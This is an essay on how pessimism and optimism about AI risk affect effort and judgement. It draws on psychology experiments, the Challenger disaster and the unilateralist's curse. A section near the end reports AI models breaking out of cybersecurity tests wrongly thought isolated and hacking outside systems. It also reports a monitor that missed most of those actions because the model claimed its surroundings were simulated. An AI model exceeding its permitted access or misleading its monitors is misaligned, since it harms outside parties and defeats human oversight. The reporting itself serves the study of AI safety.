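On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky proposed a way to keep working when the odds of success are very low. He announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had co-founded, had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He recognized that few people can get excited about doubling the chance of survival from 0% to 0%, so he suggested a different goal, helping humanity die with slightly more dignity.

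The date and the title were a joke, but the proposal was mostly serious. Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity. This measure gives credit to projects that barely change the probability of survival. If that probability is 0.1%, a project that doubles the odds adds only a tenth of a percentage point. But ten such projects, one after another, would raise it to slightly more than 50%. The last would add about 17 points, though it would double the odds just as the first did.

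So despite its name, the strategy asks people to raise the chance of survival as far as they can. Yudkowsky called it ridiculous to read the strategy as a reason to stop fighting. He did admit that low odds had affected him, as the model of effort would predict. He had worked hardest when the chance of survival looked closer to 50%, burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard.

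Yudkowsky chose such a bleak phrase partly to guard against wishful thinking. People who face terrible odds are tempted to assume that a favourite scheme will work, because otherwise everyone will die. He warned that they seldom stop at one assumption. Someone who makes three, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.8% chance of existing. He also rejected lying about the odds to keep people's spirits up, because nobody would then believe the liars if a real opportunity appeared.

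His warning applies to much of the case against pessimism. A researcher might well work harder if they believed humanity's chances were 50% when the evidence supported 5%. But that false belief would mislead them about everything else that depends on the odds, such as whether to support a pause.

Many readers hated the post. The most popular reply swore at it and said that, emotionally, making dignity the goal was the same as giving up. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, accepted the strategy but thought the name would put people off. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he pointed out that "dying with dignity" normally refers to terminally ill patients who accept death. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which cards, or "outs", could still win the game and plays as though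 one of them will come up. Ladish also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail.

Commenters objected to the replacement because a *Magic* player can often work out every card that would help, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. People who think they have found the only way might take reckless risks for it and ruin other chances they hadn't noticed. Ladish thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to make good plans. One commenter defended dignity on the practical grounds that when every plan seems to have a 0% chance of working, people can't rank plans by their chances but may still be able to tell which is more dignified.

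Counting in log-odds is also open to a mathematical objection. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the chance of survival is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is really 50%. By the earlier model, about 96% of the expected benefit of their work comes from the more hopeful possibility. They should therefore favour projects that would help if their pessimism is mistaken, even though they think it probably isn't. Counting dignity points hides this, because a bit earned in a hopeless world counts as much as a bit earned in a promising one. This reasoning differs from the wishful thinking Yudkowsky warned about, because the person still gives the hopeful possibility only a 10% chance.

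It's unclear from the reactions whether the post did more to discourage people or to motivate them. Unlike Ladish's researcher, one reader wrote that it had helped convince them to try to solve alignment, because they could no longer assume that experts would do it. MIRI stayed open, but in a later account of its plans, it expected policy and communications to take priority over research. Its pessimism about alignment had changed what it worked on, which was sensible if Yudkowsky was right about the technical problem but a loss for alignment research if he was too gloomy.

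## What experiments show about fear, hope and effort

For decades, psychologists have tested how fear and hope affect effort. They have frightened people about cigarettes and tetanus, told them that the climate is collapsing, and asked them to daydream about success. More recently, researchers have measured how people react to the idea that AI might kill everyone. If gloomy messages generally make people give up, at least some of these experiments should show it.

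### Frightening people into action

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to persuade people to act on it, for example by getting vaccinated or stopping smoking. Some health campaigners rely on fear appeals, while others think they backfire. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of a group that received a frightening message with those of a group that received a milder message or none.

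The average effect was small, *d* = 0.29, in the direction the message recommended. The statistic *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.29 puts the average person in the frightened group ahead of 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions under which fear appeals backfire and found none.

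Fear worked better with some messages than with others:

| What the message did | Average effect (*d*) | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Said that people could act, or that acting would help | 0.43 | 92 |
| Said neither | 0.21 | 154 |
| Asked for a single action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 82 |
| Asked for repeated action, such as regular exercise | 0.21 | 166 |

Several theories hold that fear works only when a message also reassures people that they can do something about the danger. The results contradict the strongest version, which holds that fear without reassurance makes people do less. Messages without any reassurance still had a positive effect, though only half as large as messages with it. The difference was much bigger in an experiment by Wong and Cappella, where a frightening message with strong reassurance raised people's intentions to act by 0.81, while one with weak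 reassurance had almost no effect.

In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05). The margin of error ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

Reassurance can mean telling people that the remedy works or that they are capable of carrying it out. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, many of them from the earlier collection. Messages that said the remedy works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that didn't address this. Telling people that they were capable made no clear difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). However, only one experiment varied the two kinds of reassurance independently, so other differences between the messages could explain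 part of these results.

Some messages in the collection cast doubt on the remedy, such as by saying that people can catch HIV even if they use a condom. These messages still had a positive effect of 0.23. Telling AI researchers that their methods may not work is a little like this, so the result is mildly reassuring for pessimists who do it. But people who read the HIV message already know that condoms help, while a reader told that every alignment plan will fail has no comparable remedy to rely on.

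Many of these experiments measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour. It compared showing people a tetanus flipchart with and without frightening material, and found no difference in how many had the vaccine. The evidence on behaviour is better across health topics as a whole. In the studies Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, messages that stressed both how bad a danger was and how likely it was to affect the reader changed behaviour, with an effect size between 0.24 and 0.63.

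The topic may matter too. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for those about the environment. One plausible reason is that people can protect themselves by getting screened for cancer, whereas one person's emissions hardly affect the climate. Most people's influence over AI is closer to their influence over the climate.

### Doom about the climate

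The largest experiment on doom messages concerns the climate. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The researchers then measured four things:

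- belief in climate change, on a scale from 0 to 100
- support for climate policies, on the same scale
- willingness to share a fact about the climate on social media
- effort on a dull task in which people searched for certain combinations of digits, with a real tree planted for each page they finished, up to eight

The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise, and it did so even among people who mostly didn't believe in climate change. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group, and it lowered support for climate policies among people whose initial belief was low or moderate. No exercise moved average belief or policy support by more than 2.6 points, and the doom message did not have the largest effect on either.

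Whether a campaigner would conclude from this that doom messaging works or backfires depends on whether they count shares or trees. Many people learn about AI risk on social media, where the most alarming posts may spread furthest, but the popularity of those posts is poor evidence that they lead anyone to act.

The result for trees fits the theory that gloom makes people feel helpless, which Vlasceanu and colleagues mention as a possibility. But three other exercises also seemed to reduce tree planting, and two of them were not gloomy. In one, people wrote a letter for a child to read in the future, and in the other, they were invited to join in and work together. The exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five other exercises, not including the doom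 message, increased planting.

Plain facts don't guarantee action either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later study that compared climate messages, found that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour.

Experts are also bad at predicting such effects. In a companion study to the 63-country experiment, academics and members of the public tried to predict the results for American participants. The academics did better than the public on belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effect on tree planting. Claims that talk of doom obviously motivates or paralyses people therefore deserve some suspicion, as does Huang's claim that it scares off useful investment.

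### Daydreams and obstacles

Kevin Kelly thinks it is much harder to build a good future without first imagining it. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has spent years studying what happens when people imagine getting what they want, and her results are discouraging for people who do nothing more than imagine.

In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) prompted people to fantasise about the future in four experiments and measured their energy through physical signs and behaviour. People who had pictured an ideal future had less energy afterwards than people who had questioned in their fantasies whether it would happen, or whose fantasies were negative or neutral. Sevincer and Oettingen (2014) describe how positive fantasies weaken the body's normal response to a challenge, in which the heart and blood vessels supply more oxygen and nutrients.

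One explanation, from Oettingen and Gollwitzer's *From Feeling Good to Doing Good* (2019), is that people who indulge in a fantasy already feel accomplished and happy, and then put in little effort and have little success. Kappes and Oettingen, quoted by the British Psychological Society, recommend fantasies that "depict obstacles, problems and setbacks" to people who need energy to succeed.

These experiments concern pleasant daydreams, which are different from a belief that success is likely. An engineer can be confident that alignment is solvable without daydreaming about it. Kelly's scenarios are also meant to help people choose what to build, and they can be useful for that even if picturing them is relaxing. But the experiments do count against the idea that cheerful pictures alone can offset gloom about AI.

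Oettingen's alternative is mental contrasting, in which a person imagines the future they want and then considers what stands in the way. A job-seeker might picture the first day in a new post and then think about the interview they haven't prepared for. *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues, 2005), whose first study had 63 students, found that contrasting ties people's commitment closely to their expectations. Those who expect to succeed commit more strongly, and those who don't are more likely to let the goal go. The same happened when people imagined a future they feared and contrasted it with the good things about the present.

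So mental contrasting doesn't make everyone try harder. After the exercise, a researcher who thinks a particular alignment method could work might be determined to finish work on it, while a colleague who thinks the method is hopeless might drop it. Dropping it would be sensible if the colleague had a better project to move to, but it would be a loss if they gave up on alignment altogether.

### Preparing for the worst

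Before an exam or a speech, some people deliberately set their expectations low and go through everything that might go wrong, often despite having done well in the past. The psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor called this strategy defensive pessimism.

Earlier research had suggested that anxiety and low expectations both harm performance. The two experiments in *Defensive pessimism* (1986) point to an exception. The first indicated that some people use low expectations to keep their anxiety from becoming debilitating. In a companion paper, Norem and Cantor (1986) found that optimists protected themselves from disappointment after a bad result, whereas defensive pessimists seemed to have prepared themselves beforehand.

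Wellesley College's *Professor Julie Norem talks with the Globe and the Globe and Mail* (2013) reports Norem's view, based on her research, that anxious people do better with defensive pessimism than when they try to be optimistic. She said that someone who has talked themselves into feeling cheerful may still be crippled by anxiety when the moment they dread arrives.

This suggests that telling a worried AI researcher to cheer up could be bad advice. It doesn't suggest that a calm researcher should start worrying, since Norem describes a benefit for people who are already anxious. Defensive pessimism also works through preparation. A student who imagines failing an exam can list topics to revise, and an engineer who imagines a model deceiving its testers can design a better test. But a p(doom) of 90% is a forecast for the whole world, most of which the person can't control, and someone could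 hold it for years without thinking about any particular failure.

Defensive pessimists expect a bad result but prepare anyway, and they don't believe their efforts are useless. This makes them forecast pessimists but, in practice, active optimists.

### What AI-risk messages do to the public

Critics often say that talk of AI doom distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none.

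Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reduce worry about AI's ability to cause present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and showed no reliable change in the third.

The best evidence that reading about existential risk distracts people from present harms came from the second experiment. People who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, but the difference was 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect. Across all groups, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

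These results answer the complaint about distraction, but only for public worry. People can easily worry about extinction and present harms at once, but foundations have limited budgets and legislatures have limited time. Stories about extinction could therefore still draw money and legislative time away from present harms.

A longer text had a clearer effect in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The study mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were human affects readers' opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from articles about severe risks. Afterwards, these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe.

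The loss of confidence in testing could affect how hard people work to improve it. Research on fear appeals found that messages were most effective when they said the remedy works, and testing is one of the main remedies for dangerous AI, so doom writing that persuades people that tests don't work may weaken their motivation to improve them. It could also persuade them that better tests are urgent. Hou and colleagues did not measure what readers did next. They also asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may account for some of the drop in confidence.

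An event at Harvard University in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book produced larger changes. It included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee's estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%, and that 96% agreed afterwards that the risk should be a global priority. Estimates changed least among people who already knew the subject well.

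The 89 people who answered both surveys had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. The survey asked about the risk if AI development continues unimpeded, so someone could answer 70% and still think that governments will step in and that the real risk is much lower. The attendees may therefore have become more convinced that action is necessary without becoming more fatalistic.

People who know AI well seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes an experiment in which AI experts read short texts about safety. They liked an excerpt about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell best. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to rule out chance. This fits both the pattern at Harvard and the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that eight weeks of debate hardly changed anyone's forecast.

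### Which warnings mobilise people

Some campaigners who take extinction seriously think talking about it is bad strategy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers want the public to demand regulation, so they had no obvious reason to play down a message that worked.

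Their explanation is less convincing than their result. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive and lead them to dismiss messages like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". This argument comes from terror management theory, which concerns how people cope with knowing they will die. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about when mentioning death should help or harm a fear appeal, and the data supported none. A simpler explanation is that people find job losses more believable than extinction, as the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did.

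Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that some people respond weakly to AI risk because it is so unlike anything they have experienced. They contrast it with nuclear war in 1983, when *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack, changed public opinion. Many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules appealed to all of the groups. The story began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophes, including extinction. Focus groups are too small to show how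 large the effect is, or whether the order of the story matters.

Neither study shows that messages about existential risk discourage people from acting, because a message can be less effective than the others and still be more effective than no message.

### From the public to the people who build AI

None of the experiments described here measured what engineers build. Most recorded what members of the public or students thought, intended or did shortly after receiving a message. People who work on AI may hear predictions of doom every week for years, and they also have salaries, colleagues and professional ambitions to consider. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that members of the AI safety community are unusually able to think about mortal danger and remain effective. If so, studies of the public overstate how much these predictions discourage people already working on AI safety, but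 may describe the effect on potential recruits fairly well.

Fear had half as much effect on repeated actions as on single ones, and this difference probably carries over to alignment research, which takes years of repeated work. A frightening book might easily persuade a programmer to sign an open letter but have little influence on what they do at work two years later.

A fear appeal also counts as successful when people do what it recommends, whether or not that solves the problem. By that measure, a warning against building advanced AI works if it leads a talented engineer to leave the field. This gives some support to Huang's claim that warnings can keep people and money out of AI, but not to his further claim that the people and money would have made AI safer.

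This evidence counts against the broad claim that pessimism reduces effort. Frightening messages slightly increase action on average, anxious people can use low expectations to prepare, and pleasant fantasies can reduce energy. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that pessimism is unhelpful when it convinces people that nothing they do will work. Frightening messages are about twice as effective when they say that the remedy works, and people who weigh a goal against its obstacles tend to give it up if they don't expect to succeed. The narrower claim is a criticism of fatalism, and it applies more to whether people think the risk can be reduced than to their p(doom).

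A doctor who warns about a disease can reassure patients by recommending a vaccine, but pessimists about AI can't offer the same reassurance, because nobody has a proven method for aligning a superintelligence. They can honestly recommend smaller remedies, such as a test that catches a known kind of failure. Those who think only an international halt would help can recommend one, but that gives engineers very little to build.

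## How optimism can hide hazards

Optimism makes people more likely to miss a flaw that ruins their project, even when they work hard on it. It can lead them to accept risks they should refuse, allow too little time for a job, and treat a fault as harmless because it hasn't hurt anyone yet. When several developers can each launch a dangerous technology, the most optimistic one decides for everyone whether it gets launched.

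### Bets with no second try

The novelist Karl von Wendt began his first book at 43, when the company he had founded was struggling. Twenty publishers rejected it, and nobody wanted the next two. The fourth became a bestseller, and he has published almost 70 books since. He has also founded four companies, none of them very successful, and guesses that he has spent about 80% of his time on failures.

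Von Wendt told this story in response to AI Optimism, an initiative by Belrose and Pope, who think AI is easy to control. He defines optimism as a tendency to give too much weight to good outcomes and too little to bad ones. He thinks this bias helped him because his failures did little harm. He wrote in his spare time and never took on large debts for his companies, so a rejection meant little more than some wasted effort and disappointment.

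Suppose each book a writer publishes has a 10% chance of success. After 20 books, the writer has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). But if each meal of unidentified wild mushrooms has a 5% chance of killing the person who eats it, that person has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 meals (0.95²⁰). Persistence helps the writer, who can fail many times and still succeed, but it is dangerous when a single failure is fatal.

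Von Wendt welcomes optimism about particular methods of making AI safe, because the worst result is usually wasted time. He objects when people use optimism about controlling superintelligence to justify building it as fast as possible.

A commenter replied that Belrose and Pope use the word differently, to mean that they have looked at the evidence and believe AI will probably go well, which isn't a bias. The same commenter asked whether von Wendt would also demand caveats from doomers. These are fair objections, because calling someone an optimist doesn't refute their forecast. But even a carefully reasoned forecast can be wrong, and some errors do more harm than others.

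Suppose launching a system brings a benefit *B* if it goes well and a loss of 99*B* if it goes badly. The launch is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 1%. One developer thinks the chance is 0.5% when it is really 5%, and launches. The expected result is 0.95*B* − 0.05 × 99*B*, a loss of 4*B*. Another developer thinks the chance is 5% when it is really 0.5%, and refuses. That developer gives up an expected gain of 0.5*B*, but can reconsider next year. Both estimates were wrong by a factor of ten, but the optimist's expected loss is eight times the gain the pessimist gave up.

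The comparison reverses when losses are ordinary. If a failure loses only *B*, a developer who thinks the risk is 6% when it is 60% loses 0.2*B* on average, while one who thinks it is 60% when it is 6% gives up an average gain of 0.88*B*. Optimism is the less harmful mistake for most products, which may be why technology companies are full of optimists, but it is the more harmful one when the possible loss is very large.

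In *On optimism and pessimism* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström asks whether too much optimism or too much pessimism about AI is worse. He finds arguments both ways, since such optimism can make leaders reckless and such pessimism can make people give up. He notes that "AI pessimist" can mean someone who believes researchers can't solve alignment or someone who believes people can't agree to hold back from building a dangerous AI. He thinks undue pessimism about an agreement is much more dangerous than undue pessimism about alignment because it can be self-fulfilling. A company or country that expects its rivals to press on has little reason to stop. He is especially worried about people who are optimistic about alignment and pessimistic about an agreement, because both beliefs push them to go faster.

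### Plans that run late

People tend to expect a job to take less time than it does, even when they know that similar jobs took longer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979, and *Backward planning* notes that researchers have since found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

The best-known experiments are by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even their average estimate for if everything went as badly as it possibly could was only 49 days.

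Buehler and colleagues found that people estimate how long their own projects will take by picturing the steps of their plan, and pay little attention to how past projects went. If they remember a delay, they blame it on something unusual, such as a broken computer, that they don't expect to happen again. People didn't underestimate how long others would take. An outsider who knows less about a project may therefore give a better estimate of when it will finish.

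*Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018) applies the idea to large projects and adds that planners overestimate benefits as well as underestimate costs. The "hiding hand" is a more cheerful theory by the economist Albert Hirschman, who thought it was often lucky that people didn't foresee difficulties, because they started projects they would otherwise have refused and then found creative solutions. If that were typical, unexpected benefits would usually make up for unexpected costs. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, tested this on about 2,000 of them in 2016 and found that, on average, they cost more and delivered less than planned.

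Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) found in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* that overruns on information technology projects follow a power law, which means extreme overruns are far more common than they would be on a bell curve. On a bell curve, a result at least four standard deviations above the average is about 700 times rarer than one at least two above it. Under a power law with an exponent of 2, for example, doubling the size of an overrun makes it only four times rarer, however large it already is. A manager who adds a safety margin based on typical overruns will still be unprepared for the worst ones.

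AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, but this is only an apparent exception, because those forecasters were mostly predicting other people's work. Company leaders, who were predicting their own, tended to promise results a little sooner than they delivered them. Alignment researchers are also planning their own work, so they may well underestimate how long it will take. If a three-year safety project overran by the same proportion as the students' theses, it would take almost five years. The danger is greatest if AI keeps improving faster than outsiders expect while safety work takes longer than researchers planned.

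### How a known fault comes to seem safe

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings sealing it failed in the cold. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after several earlier flights.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers and engineers had mostly followed the rules when they accepted damage to the Shuttle's O-rings. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. When an O-ring first came back damaged, the managers and engineers analysed it and decided the risk was acceptable. The Shuttle flew again safely, which seemed to confirm their decision. They compared later damage with what they had already accepted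 instead of with the original design, so each decision went only slightly further than the last. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, described much the same drift in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

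On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring would fail only if cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman pointed out that engineers build a safety factor into a bridge so that it can carry unexpected loads without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it still stands. The designers hadn't intended the rings to erode at all, and nobody understood why some eroded more than others.

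The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before *Challenger*'s last did little to show whether the managers or the engineers were right about the risk. Such a run was almost certain if the risk per flight was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, but it still had a 79% chance if the risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated. By the usual 95% standard, 24 successes in a row are enough to reject only risks above about 12% per flight.

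The true risk may have been close to that. NASA's later analysis, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of Shuttle experience to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report of the results, which put the risk of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, including *Challenger*'s last. If so, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing 24 flights without a disaster, and the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of ten and the managers by a factor of about ten thousand.

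Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep funding NASA, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, traces the problem to NASA's Moon programme. The predicted chance of a fatal accident on Apollo was so high that managers stopped the calculations to avoid alarming the public. Without those calculations, the Shuttle's designers accepted high risks without knowing how high they were.

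Apollo then landed six crews on the Moon and brought all of them home. Jones describes engineers who were seriously alarmed about the risk after a fire killed three astronauts on the ground, and their alarm may be part of the reason the later missions went well. An optimist who looked only at the landings could call the predictions a false alarm.

The drift didn't affect every part of the Shuttle. Feynman highly praised its flight software. A separate group tested each new version the way a hostile customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious, even though no flight had been in danger. The software team worked for the same agency on the same programme, so pressure from above can't fully explain the failures elsewhere.

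This history is awkward for people who expect developers to fix AI's problems as they appear. Rohin Shah's optimism, for example, depends partly on serious failures showing up first in mild forms. At NASA the mild forms did come first, but people took them as evidence of safety. Early failures give developers a chance to fix a problem only if developers don't get used to them.

### When the most hopeful developer decides

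In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, expecting that they "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but didn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed huge areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, by Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, uses Austin to illustrate a problem that can arise even if nobody is selfish and the average person judges correctly.

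The problem resembles one in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Suppose any of *N* developers could launch a project that affects everyone. The project's true value is *V*, and each developer's estimate of it has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The developers all want what is best for the world, so each goes ahead only if their estimate is above zero.

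If *V* is −1, the project is harmful, and a developer proceeds only if they overestimate *V* by more than one standard deviation, which has a 16% chance of happening. The chance that all five developers in a group hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is 58%. With 20 developers, it is 97%. Nobody in this model is biased towards optimism, but whoever happens to be most optimistic about the project determines whether it goes ahead.

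These figures are for developers who make their mistakes independently. Real developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and run similar tests, so their errors are likely to be correlated. The table shows how correlation changes the result for five developers and a project with a true value of −1. The last column shows what would happen if they agreed to follow a majority vote.

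| Developers' errors | A given developer is in favour | At least one of five is | A majority of five is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | 58% | 3% |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 16% | 41% | 11% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Independent, but all lean half a standard deviation towards optimism | 31% | 84% | 17% |
| Independent, but all lean half a standard deviation towards pessimism | 7% | 29% | 0.3% |

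When developers' errors are correlated, one of them is less likely to launch the project alone, but agreement among them is also less reassuring. The chance that all five developers wrongly support the project is about 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but about 1 in 6 if their errors are identical, because then all five are wrong whenever one is.

A shared lean towards optimism is worse, since it makes every developer more likely to proceed. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) treat this as a separate problem that adds to the curse. They note that a shared lean towards pessimism could partly cancel the curse, but suspect this would be rare.

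*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* proposes several remedies. Developers can share their evidence, or hold a vote and accept the result. If they can't communicate, each can require a higher estimate of an action's value before going ahead. In one version of the model, a developer should proceed only if their estimate is above 0.54 when two developers could act, and above 1 when four could. Under the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", developers needn't give up their own opinions.

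Society already deals with many such cases. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. The chemist should pass it on, because it would go through years of testing before reaching patients. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for very rare disasters, new technologies and fields with little regulation, and that future AI falls into all three categories.

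The model also assumes that everyone is trying to do good, but a company that expects to collect most of the profits from a system and bear little of the harm may proceed even if it judges the danger correctly. Fear of catastrophe doesn't reliably slow developers either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race between two AI developers, implies that those who worry most can have the strongest incentive to hurry if they trust their own safeguards more than a rival's.

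### The tests that weren't isolated

Claude models were able to break into outside systems during security tests because people had wrongly assumed the tests were isolated. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the same outside partner had built all four tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, says that neither company knew the tests were connected to the internet. Anthropic looked for problems only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. The earliest incident happened in January, but an initial search missed it and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

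A second barrier might have contained the mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Two barriers that each fail 1% of the time will both fail only 0.01% of the time, provided their failures are independent.

That condition can be hard to meet. After the incidents, Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the records of the most serious case. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The monitor was a poor second barrier because it was likely to fail whenever the model's reasoning led to a convenient conclusion.

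Anthropic also revised its first interpretation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. By September, it blamed the models' biased reasoning as well. The company said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It had reported milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, but its tests before release had not detected anything this severe.

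Optimism does not fully explain the incidents. Anthropic's leaders worry about AI more than most of the industry does, and nothing in the assessment suggests that the company's staff were unusually optimistic. Someone with a high p(doom) can still forget to check a network connection, because worrying about AI in general does not ensure that they think through how a particular test could go wrong.

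### Imagining that the project has failed

The premortem is a method for doing that kind of thinking. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how professionals make decisions, popularised it in a 2007 article for *Harvard Business Review*. Before a project starts, its leader tells the team to imagine that it has already failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes silently writing down reasons for the failure. Then they take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons are listed, and the team uses the list to improve the plan.

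A premortem does for a team roughly what defensive pessimism does for an anxious individual. It also makes criticism easier, because raising a worry is a useful contribution, whereas doubting the plan in an ordinary meeting can seem disloyal. A team planning a security test could start by imagining that its model had reached the internet, and someone might then ask who had checked the connection.

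In experiments published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, participants came up with more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. The experiments didn't test whether those reasons would prove correct, so supporters go too far when they cite them, as they often do, to claim that imagining a failure as a fact makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it.

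In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran a better test, asking 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses. Lowering confidence is useful if teams are usually overconfident. But the experiment measured confidence, so a method that lowered it for good and bad plans alike would have done just as well.

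Research is mixed on whether imagining problems reduces the planning fallacy. In 2010 Buehler, Griffin and Johanna Peetz reported that the bias shrank when people considered obstacles and described in detail how a task might take much longer than expected. But students who imagined that everything about their theses would go wrong still underestimated the time they would need by a week. People seem to imagine milder problems than the ones they run into, so teams should also look up how long similar projects took.

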